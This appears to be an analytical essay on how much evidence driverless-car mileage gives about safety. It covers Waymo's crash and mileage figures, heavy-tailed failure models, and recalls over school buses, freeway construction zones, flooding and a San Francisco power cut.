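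Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven the most driverless miles in the United States. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel and were adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, they would have passed 275 million about a week later. Alphabet's chief executive has since put the total above 300 million, according to a Chinese news item from late October, 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

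Few people expected this so soon. When Waymo was giving a little over 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* estimated that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average US driver. Tesla is far behind. It claimed 10 million autonomous miles in December 2026, but Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that it did not make clear whether this included supervised driving.

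However, 275 million miles are enough only if nobody has died. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault. If the test includes them too, three deaths raise the required distance to about 710 million miles.

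That count is biased against Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once however many vehicles were involved, whereas this one attributes the whole death to the Waymo vehicle. A tester could instead count only deaths that the driverless car caused. But the human benchmark would also have to exclude deaths that the driver did not cause, and showing that a car beats a lower benchmark takes more miles. Halving the benchmark, for example, doubles the required distance to 550 million miles.

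The benchmark is uncertain for other reasons too. The figure of 1.09 covers all US roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets. The figure has also fallen from 1.73 in 1994. In its own comparisons, Waymo adjusts the human figures for vehicle type, road type and city, as a company researcher explains in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026).

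Driverless cars have driven enough miles to compare their rates of injuries and ordinary crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo's reported rate of injury crashes is 82% below the human rate, and by the formula above, a difference that large takes at most a few million miles to detect. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, compares crash rates after about 50 million driverless miles. It reports an overall rate 68% lower than for human drivers, although the rate in Austin, where the sample was small, was 4% higher. A low injury rate makes a low death rate more likely but doesn't prove it, since the rare situations that kill people may differ from those that cause most injuries.

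The national total also combines quite different places. Waymo counted 80.6 million driverless miles in Phoenix by March 2026, the most of any city. Even with no deaths, that mileage would only rule out death rates above 3.7 per 100 million miles in Phoenix, more than three times the national human rate. Atlanta's 8.6 million miles through the end of June would only rule out rates above 35 per 100 million.

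### Why a software update weakens the evidence

The calculation assumes that F is the same for every mile. Waymo's miles go back to 2020, and the software has changed many times since. An update can remove old failures and introduce new ones, and the miles driven before it contain no examples of the new ones. If Waymo released one major version a quarter and counted only the current version's miles, it would have about 50 million. If no one died in those miles, they would rule out death rates above 6 per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the human rate.

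Resetting the mile count to zero after every software update is too strict, because most of the software usually stays the same and engineers test each update before release. But the case for counting the old miles has to rest on those tests, so the strength of the tests limits what anyone can claim. If engineers are 90% sure that an update has not pushed the death rate above the benchmark, even a billion faultless miles with the previous version cannot make them more than 90% sure that the new version meets it. Only miles driven with the new version can raise that confidence. A new city or type of road has a similar effect even if the software stays the same, because it changes how often the car encounters each situation.

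A reliability researcher makes a related objection to Kalra and Paddock in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list. Nobody develops a car without taking precautions, so it is more realistic to calculate how much driving adds to the confidence people had beforehand. The researcher and colleagues later extended this approach to allow for changes in the car or its use. They still found strong claims hard to prove, and the result depends heavily on people's initial confidence.

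### A hundred kinds of surprise or a hundred thousand

Long test drives also reveal faults that engineers can repair. How much this helps depends on how many different faults there are. Koopman (2018) illustrates this in *Software Risk and Autonomy* with a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Its developers would record about 1,000 surprises in a billion test miles.

Suppose there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs on average once in 100 million miles. Each kind will then appear about ten times in a billion-mile test. The chance of missing a particular kind is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, so the developers will almost certainly see all 100 and, if every repair works, eliminate them.

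Now suppose there are 100,000 kinds, each of which comes up once in 100 billion miles. The car still meets a surprise every million miles. But the expected number of appearances of each kind in a billion miles is only 0.01, and the number of different kinds that the developers see is

100,000 × (1 − e^(−0.01)) ≈ 995

The developers can repair about 1% of the kinds. The other 99% continue to occur, so the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million miles to 1 ÷ 0.99 = 1.01 million. They have driven as far as they would with 100 kinds and made about ten times as many repairs, with almost no benefit.

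The cars would have to drive about 69 billion miles to encounter half of the 100,000 kinds of failure, which would take nearly 350 years at Waymo's pace of 50 million miles a quarter. If there were only 100 kinds, the cars would encounter half of them within 69 million miles. Both figures assume that each repair works and creates no new fault.

If a road has both common and rare kinds of surprise, rapid early improvement could mislead developers into thinking that few faults remain. Suppose half of all surprises come from 50 kinds that each occur once in 100 million miles, and the other half from 50,000 kinds that each occur once in 100 billion. Fixing the faults found in the first billion miles would remove nearly all of the first half and double the distance between surprises to about 2 million miles. Fixing those found in the next billion would increase that distance by only about 1%.

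### Which example does the road resemble?

Koopman did not claim to know. His slide on the real world has a question mark after the words "Heavy Tail Distribution".

A test log could help to settle the question. With 100 kinds of surprise, nearly every surprise in the log would have several others like it, while with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 would be the only one of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, takes the share of such one-offs as the probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind. That probability would be close to zero with 100 kinds and about 99% with 100,000. The result depends on how finely engineers sort the surprises, since a fallen cable and a loose fire hose could count as one kind or two. No robotaxi company seems to have published such a count.

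The public evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes incidents that have little in common. One car tracked the front half of an articulated bus, ignored the rear half and drove into it. Another got stuck in wet concrete after entering a construction zone. A group of cars stopped in the street when a concert elsewhere in the area overloaded the mobile phone network. We would expect such variety if roads present many kinds of surprise, but a list of memorable incidents also favours unusual ones.

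Their list also includes repeated failures. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, enough for engineers to study and fix the problem. Real driving therefore probably resembles the mixed case, with some frequent kinds of failure and an unknown number of rare ones. New problems still appear after hundreds of millions of miles, and TechRadar's *Waymo pulls driverless taxis from all US highways* reports that California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways in late 2026.

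Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that its cars deal with one-in-a-million events every week and that finding every edge case on the road is impossible. At Waymo's mileage, an event that happens once in a million miles would come up about four times a week. But this frequency would be the same whether the events were of 100 kinds or 100,000.

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman argues that a heavy tail could stop developers from reaching acceptable safety by driving until something fails and then fixing it. He suggests generalising from observed surprises to whole classes of unusual situations, in effect reducing the number of kinds. If each repair covered 1,000 of the 100,000 kinds, the example would become the easy one again. He also thinks cars need to detect when they have met something unfamiliar, so that they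 can stay safe without knowing what it is.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that dangerous events are so rare among the vast number of possible situations that nearly all driving data contain very little information about them. They call this the *curse of rarity* and consider it the essential difficulty, rather than the shape of the tail. The problem grows as the car improves. If a car fails once in 100,000 miles, its engineers get ten failures to learn from in a million miles. Once it fails only once in 10 million miles, collecting ten failures takes 100 million miles.

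Liu and Feng also prove that ordinary samples can make training much noisier when dangerous ones are rare. A network learns by averaging the parameter changes calculated from individual samples. Suppose that a fraction p of the samples are dangerous and that the changes from ordinary samples cancel out on average. In any limited batch they do not cancel exactly, so they add noise without helping the network learn about danger. Liu and Feng compare the usual average with one that sets the contribution of every ordinary sample to zero. Both give the right answer on average, but the variance of the usual one is at least 1/p times as large, which is at least a million times if one sample in a million is dangerous.

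Under the same assumptions, the average change that the network should learn is also at most proportional to p. The number of samples needed to distinguish this signal from the noise therefore grows as 1/p² with the usual average, but only as 1/p when the ordinary samples contribute nothing. If p is one in a million, 1/p² is a trillion and 1/p is a million.

The factor of 1/p applies only if dangerous and ordinary samples change the network's parameters by about the same amount. Liu and Feng expect this to be roughly true at the start of training, when the parameters are random. If a crash carries a large penalty, dangerous samples may have a much stronger effect, and filtering would help less. Engineers also have to decide which samples are dangerous, which Liu and Feng acknowledge is difficult. Standard ways of rebalancing data will not be enough on their own, since they usually handle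 imbalances below 1,000 to 1, and those in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to 1.

Liu and Feng are right that the shape of the tail does not matter for every purpose. The mileage calculation, for instance, gives the same answer for both of Koopman's roads because both have the same overall rate of surprises. But developers still need to know how many kinds of surprise there are, because that number determines whether repairing the failures in a test log makes the car much safer.

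### Mobileye's argument that learning slows in the tail

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) of Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, make a related argument about learning from human driving in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*. Their argument starts from the premises that rare situations follow a heavy-tailed distribution and that recordings show only the action the driver chose, even though ordinary situations often allow more than one correct action, such as merging left or right.

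Consider a rare situation with probability p in a network that learns from T examples. It appears about pT times, and each time it moves the relevant parameter in the right direction, so the signal grows in proportion to pT. The ordinary examples move the same parameter at random, because they record a choice between equally good actions. Random steps partly cancel, so their total grows only as √T, and in a network with d input dimensions only about 1/√d of each step affects this parameter. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

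pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

For the network to learn the situation, this ratio must reach about 1, which requires T to be about 1/(dp²). A situation that is ten times rarer therefore takes a hundred times as much data. Liu and Feng's model also gives a 1/p² dependence, for the same reason: common examples that contain no information about the rare case still disturb what the network has learned about it.

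Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then assume that the i-th most common of the rare situations has a probability proportional to 1/i^β. The smaller β is, the heavier the tail. The share of situations that the network still gets wrong then falls as

T^(−(β − 1)/(2β))

With β = 1.25, the exponent is −0.1, so halving the error takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data, and reducing it a hundredfold takes 10²⁰ times as much. They say that research on language models has found exponents at least this small.

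The numbers depend strongly on β, which they chose for the example and did not measure on roads. With β = 2, the exponent is −0.25, and halving the error takes only 16 times as much data. Their model network is very simple, and the correct answer in each rare situation is arbitrary, so learning one doesn't help the network with any other. The hidden lava in LavaGrid reflects the same worst-case assumption. Real hazards have more in common, and Liu and Feng point out that people usually learn to drive in under a hundred hours, without meeting most of the hazards they later handle.

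Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the argument, which ends by directing readers to the company's own way around the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua claim only that collecting more data brings diminishing returns, not that a system trained end to end on driving data cannot work. That weaker claim fits the mathematics and leaves room for methods that change which examples the network learns from.

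### Training the traffic to challenge the car

Dense deep reinforcement learning, which Feng, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, is one such method. In a simulator, the driverless car being tested runs its own software, while a reinforcement learning agent controls the vehicles around it. The agent learns manoeuvres that challenge the car, such as suddenly changing lanes in front of it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because critical moments are rare, a problem called the curse of rarity. For most of a drive, the other vehicles are too far away for their actions to matter, so those moments provide almost no information about which manoeuvres are dangerous. The method uses safety measures to identify the critical moments and trains the agent only on them. Under the assumptions of Liu and Feng's theorem, if one moment in 1,000 is critical, dropping the rest cuts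 the variance of each learning step by a factor of at least 1,000. They also report a large reduction in experiments.

The attacker that beat KataGo could play any legal move. Simulated traffic with the same freedom would produce crashes, but it would not show how often the car crashes among real drivers. To estimate that rate, testers have to use importance sampling and give each dangerous manoeuvre a weight that reflects how often real drivers make it. Liu and Feng note that earlier tests of this kind could become very inefficient in complex traffic because the estimates varied widely. Many were limited to short scenes with only a few moving vehicles. Concentrating on critical moments can help here too, because if the traffic behaves normally the rest of the time, only a few choices need a weight.

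The speed-up is only useful if the simulated traffic is realistic. As with Frank and colleagues' simulated link failures, the estimated rate will be wrong if the simulator misjudges how often dangerous events happen. Liu and Feng warn that inaccurate simulations can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is, and so misdirect its development. Even a small error in predicting how a pedestrian will move can change whether a simulated encounter ends in a collision.

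Simulated road users must also respond to the car. Waymo found that replaying recorded traffic was not enough, because the recorded vehicles keep to their original paths whatever the car does. It uses *closed-loop* simulation, in which the surrounding traffic reacts when the car brakes or swerves, and says that this reveals rare events before its cars meet them on the road. Koopman was more sceptical, warning in 2018 slides that a simulation tests only what its designers have thought of. An agent that controls simulated vehicles can discover dangerous combinations of manoeuvres that nobody planned, but it cannot test the car against an overloaded phone network or wet concrete unless someone has built these into the simulator.

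## Waymo's robotaxis at school buses and freeway construction zones: failures after the repair

Waymo has driven enough miles to show that its cars seldom injure anyone, but mileage does not show whether a repair will work when a car next encounters the situation that exposed the fault. In 2025 and 2026 the company updated thousands of cars after some passed stopped school buses, and did so again after others drove into freeway construction zones. Both kinds of failure recurred after the updates.

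### What Waymo has disclosed about training

Waymo's researchers have published experiments that combine imitation of recorded human driving with reinforcement learning in simulation. But the company has not published enough for outsiders to tell whether a given robotaxi decision comes from imitation, reinforcement learning or rules that engineers wrote. Its recall reports on school buses and construction zones describe what the software predicts and prioritizes, but don't mention any training method.

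The failures therefore cannot show what is specifically wrong with reinforcement learning, but they are relevant to two problems that reinforcement learning agents also have. A system can handle almost all of its driving well and still mishandle one kind of situation, and a change to one part of the software can alter behaviour elsewhere. The road record also includes the dates of repairs and counts of some failures before and after each one.

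### Nineteen violations that no bus driver reported

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describes the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened its investigation. The car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove away down the other side past the stop arm. A local television station broadcast a video of the incident. Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

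The news led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check the recordings from its buses' cameras. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo, according to the district's assistant police chief in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But by 20 November the district had found 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

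The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets for four hours each morning and four each evening on school days. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. A robotaxi recall is a formal notice of a defect and its remedy, and the cars usually stay in service.

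### How an update made cars stop waiting

Waymo designed its software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, this feature caused no trouble at school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes treated a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus as being in the bus's way. The car then drove on to clear the road while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

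In a simple model, such a change can reverse a decision. Suppose waiting carries a penalty of 10p, where p is the estimated probability that the car is blocking the bus, and driving on carries a fixed penalty of 5. With p = 0.2, the penalty for waiting is 2 and the car stays. If new software raises the estimate to 0.8 on the same street, with the same penalty settings, the penalty for waiting is 8 and the car drives on. These numbers are only an illustration, because Waymo has not published how its software weighs such considerations. A reinforcement learning agent penalized for both delays and violations could learn a trade-off with the same weakness.

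Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in school-bus violations. The company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, a car should no longer prioritise getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. Waymo knew of no collisions related to the behaviour.

The August release probably does not explain every violation. Waymo traced 12 citations to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. But Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December, according to the district's police in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, which leaves at least eight that Waymo had not linked to this defect. The Austin count also goes back to August, though most cars did not get the new release until mid-September,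 and Atlanta schools counted nine violations over a period that began in May (Education Week, 2026). Any violation from before the release must have had another cause.

Rates per mile can also make this failure look rarer than it was. Waymo's cars drove about 14 million miles in the seven weeks of those 12 citations, or more than a million miles per citation, but most of those miles were nowhere near a stopped school bus. The more relevant rate for a parent is how often a Waymo drives past a stopped school bus when it encounters one. Calculating it requires the number of encounters as well as the number of violations.

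### The violations that followed

Some of the violations in early November may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, but the later ones involved cars that had. On 1 December, a Waymo in Austin passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. On 19 December, another slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. By then, the district's cameras had recorded at least 22 violations, with children visible in seven of the videos.

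On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus before any other vehicle did. The car sent a query to a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, reports that six vehicles passed the bus during that stop, the Waymo and five ordinary passenger vehicles. A week later, a Waymo passed a bus while children were waiting to cross, which brought Waymo's Austin total to at least 24 such incidents, according to Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*.

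The district also tried to help train Waymo's cars. A Waymo spokesperson told The Independent that the company and the district had jointly collected data on "various light patterns and conditions" and that its cars had improved materially since the update. WIRED reported in March 2026 that the attempt had not worked. Koopman cites the article as evidence that retraining does not always fix a problem.

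In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal review of the repair, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

Both statements can be true if violations continued through the winter and then became rare. But the Austin figures alone do not show that most incidents came after the repair, since 19 of the 24 violations known by late January had happened by 20 November. NHTSA must know of many later incidents missing from that total, or have left many of the earlier ones out of its review.

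Waymo's reply deserves some weight, because something probably did improve. At least four violations in Austin followed the update in about eight school weeks. At that rate, the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November would have produced about ten more, and the chance of seeing none would be e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. However, this calculation assumes that the district kept checking its recordings and issuing citations as before. No one in Austin knew about the first violations until the district looked for them, so later ones could also have gone unnoticed if it checked less.

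### Freeway construction zones, before and after the June repair

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In April 2026, in six incidents on two days, its cars drove past signs marking closed freeway ramps in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put some operational safeguards in place. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes under construction. One passenger said his car sped up among the construction signs while police pursued it.

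Waymo stopped freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it said the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo had traced the school-bus defect to a single release, but this recall covers software going back to March 2022. The weakness may have gone unnoticed for years because the cars did little freeway driving.

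The repair was correspondingly broader. Waymo improved the software's recognition of construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might already be in one. It also changed how it identifies planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the wider return at the end of July.

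The failures resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's next recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to overtake police during a traffic break, when patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

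On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its fix works. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets but continued tests with specialists behind the wheel.

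Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of the month. The other concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision involving a Waymo that had been obeying an officer until something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had completed the software update for the intersection problem on 6 November.

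The June repair did not clearly change the number of incidents. Waymo's reports describe 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Waymo had expanded its fleet and added Austin to its freeway network in the meantime, so the rate per freeway mile may have fallen. The list of later incidents starts in October, more than three months after the repair. The repair may have worked until new software or new roads exposed another weakness, but the available reports are not enough to tell.

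The incidents also came in clusters, which makes them harder to count as evidence. Five of the six in Phoenix happened on one day, and all seven in the Bay Area in May also happened within a single day. Cars in a fleet run much the same software, so an arrangement of cones that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next. Human drivers who misread a closure do not all misread it in the same way. *Driving to Safety* assumes independent failures in its mileage calculations, but seven cars failing at the same closure provide little more evidence than one car of how often closures cause trouble. They do show that one unfamiliar layout can cause several dangerous incidents within hours.

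### What Waymo's crash record can and cannot settle

Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus incidents covered by its 2025 recall or in the closed-lane incidents of October and November 2026. Its overall crash record is also good. In late 2025 it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. NPR notes that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. By September 2026 Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes.

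A 91% reduction means that Waymo's cars had 9 serious-injury crashes for every 100 expected at the adjusted human rate over the same distance. If the true human rate were half that estimate, the reduction would be 82%. The estimate would have to be about 11 times the true rate for the advantage to disappear, so disputes over the benchmark could shrink Waymo's advantage but are unlikely to eliminate it.

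The comparison with human drivers is also limited because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it without being as safe as a careful driver. Waymo's mileage is mostly urban, so it provides little evidence about freeway safety. A rise in crashes can also reflect more driving. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet expanded, but that the rate per million miles was falling.

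A crash rate also leaves out dangerous acts that harm nobody. Koopman objects to treating these as harmless, because as a fleet grows, such acts will eventually hurt someone. Even if the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn were independent, having no collisions among them would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a collision risk above about 24% per incident. If one school bus violation in 100 injured a child and the fleet committed 30 a year, a child would be injured about once every three years. That is far too rare to affect the fleet's overall injury rate, but serious enough that people would want the cause removed.

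Waymo told FOX Business that its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The five other vehicles that passed the Austin bus in January suggest that human drivers are a low standard, but a single stop cannot establish a rate. Testing Waymo's claim would require counting violations and encounters with stopped buses for both Waymo's cars and human drivers on comparable streets.

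### Is a school bus an edge case?

People in the industry disagree about whether such failures count as edge cases. An analyst quoted by Tech Brew, an industry news site, describes edge cases as odd situations that are unlikely to come up in regular driving. A stopped school bus does not fit that description, and according to the article, people often leave Waymo's school-bus problems out of the category because they are relatively common. Koopman defines edge cases as situations under-represented in the training data, which could still include the school-bus problems. He complains that companies use the term to play down embarrassing incidents.

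Koopman goes further and argues that, unless equipment is defective, any mistake by a driverless car shows that it met something it had too little training on. He acknowledges that some people object. If every such mistake is taken as proof of insufficient training, then insufficient training cannot help explain any particular failure. In the school-bus recall, for example, Waymo attributes the failure to a change in predictions that set off an existing feature, and it is an open question whether more examples of school buses would have prevented that.

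#### Too little training data

The combinations of circumstances that matter are much rarer than school buses themselves. A car may meet the bus from behind, from the opposite direction or from a side street, with the stop arm extended or folded back. Koopman gives the example of a construction worker holding a stop sign. A car may recognize people, poles and signs, yet fail to account for the need to stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Useful examples can be scarce even in large datasets. Tech Brew reports that Motional, another robotaxi developer, finds less than 1% of its fleet's driving data helpful.

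This explanation fits the construction zones fairly well, since Waymo named failure to recognise them as a possible cause and its freeway service was new. It fits the autumn 2025 bus violations less well, because the recall report describes cars that had already stopped or were stopping for the bus. It could fit the later violations better. In January the car had to send a query about whether the bus's signals were active, and the joint work on light patterns suggests that Waymo saw room for improvement in recognising them. If scarce data caused those failures, more examples should have helped, and the lack of citations after March is consistent with that. But Waymo has not said which change, if any, produced the improvement.

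#### Conflicting rules

A car can also recognise everything in front of it and still prioritise the wrong rule. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck, where it should neither cross a double yellow line nor obstruct traffic. A human driver would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too. The Verge (2026) links the school-bus violations to Waymo's attempts to make its cars more assertive.

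Waymo's account of the August release supports this explanation more directly than either article does. The cars prioritized clearing the way for a bus over waiting for it. The construction-zone report describes a similar error, in which the cars prioritized avoiding other hazards over staying out of the zone. A fixed order of priorities can prevent the first error, because a car that must never pass a bus with active signals will wait even if it estimates that it is very likely in the way. But the rule only works if the car correctly detects that the signals are active. A car that estimates a 60% chance that they are active still needs a way to choose an action under that uncertainty, and a wrong answer from a remote assistant can defeat the rule altogether.

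More training data would not necessarily resolve such conflicts. If the examples come from human drivers, some will show vehicles passing stopped buses, as five did in Austin. A reinforcement learning agent would not have to copy them, but its designers would still have to choose how heavily to penalise a violation compared with a delay.

#### Repairs that do not generalise

The third explanation is that each repair covers the incidents engineers have studied and misses related ones. The November freeway incidents are the best evidence for it. Waymo had changed recognition, priorities, speed and remote support in June, yet cars were entering closed lanes again by October. The school-bus evidence is weaker because the mistaken answer in January was not the defect that the November update addressed. That violation shows that other causes of a failure remain after one is removed, not that the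 update failed. Koopman makes this point about remaining causes when he discusses roads with many kinds of surprise.

Koopman suspects that the way companies train their cars makes repairs harder. In *end-to-end* learning, one trained system turns sensor data into driving decisions, without separate parts that engineers can inspect and correct one at a time. If such a system learns a bad behavior, engineers may struggle to find the training examples that will remove it. He presents this as speculation, and Waymo's reports do not show that it applies to these failures. The analyst in Tech Brew expects end-to-end learning to help cars reason better about situations they have never seen. Both could be right, since a system might handle new situations better and still be harder to correct.

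The November recall for hand-directed intersections suggests what a broader repair might have looked like. A year earlier, cars had stopped for school buses and then set off too soon, and in 2026 they failed to stay stopped for police officers. A general requirement to remain stopped until the bus or officer clearly releases the car would cover both failures. Waymo may have tried this, and the two failures may have unrelated causes in the software. But engineers who tested the school-bus repair only at school buses would not have learned whether the failures were related.

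The federal review could provide better evidence, because NHTSA intends to identify what caused the incidents after the repair, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. If the cars were still trying to get out of the bus's way, the original fix did not work. If they misread the lights, better data might help. If the incidents had several unrelated causes, Waymo could fix each one correctly and still have cars passing school buses.

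## When a vehicle notices that something is unusual: floods, a power cut and the Cruise collision

Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a system should detect unfamiliar situations so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Robotaxis already do both. But in three incidents between 2023 and 2026, the software detected that something was wrong and the response failed. In one, a car slowed down for flood water and then drove into it. In another, during a power cut, many cars waited at dark traffic lights for overloaded staff to answer them. In the third, a car stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then pulled over with her underneath.

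These incidents don't reveal a fault specific to reinforcement learning. Cruise, for example, used a learned model to predict where road users would go, but engineers wrote the protocol that chose the car's response to a collision. Still, any agent's fallback for unfamiliar states needs to work in states its designers did not imagine.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed. SFist reports that the water swept it into a creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads they might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. It estimated that all of them had this defect. The recall report does not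 give a cause.

Slowing down is a sensible first response to many hazards, because it softens any impact and gives the sensors more time. But water deep enough to float a car can carry it away at any speed, so slowing down helps only if the car then stops. In this case, slowing down without stopping had the same result as driving on without slowing.

Stopping for every flooded lane would sometimes block traffic needlessly. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that a Waymo blocked traffic in Austin in early May because of water on the road, although witnesses said human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. SFist suggests that the defect was an overcorrection, since some earlier Waymos had stopped in traffic for small puddles. The recall report neither confirms nor rules this out.

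On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when the risk of flooding was high. This interim remedy makes the dangerous state rarer but doesn't improve what the car does in it. It also depends on someone foreseeing the flood, so a car could still drive into water from a burst main on a dry day. NHTSA's May letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy, which the company was still developing.

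Waymo might have found the defect earlier in its own records. A commenter on Koopman's essay on edge cases pointed out that for every robotaxi that got stuck in flood water, several others had probably driven through shallower water without harm. Aviation investigators study such minor incidents because these are far more common than accidents. Biagiola and Tonella trained their failure predictor on near misses for the same reason.

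### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo told state regulators that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes, however, a car first requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

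Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was young. They had worked in smaller power cuts and caused few problems early in this one. But a Waymo director told a city hearing, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, that by evening the requests were overloading the remote assistants. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and added to congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

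The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled and that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Waymo had well under 1,500 cars in the area, so the first figure is probably the number of stoppages rather than the number of cars. If so, there was about one stoppage for every five successful crossings, although the figures for stoppages and crossings may cover different hours and places.

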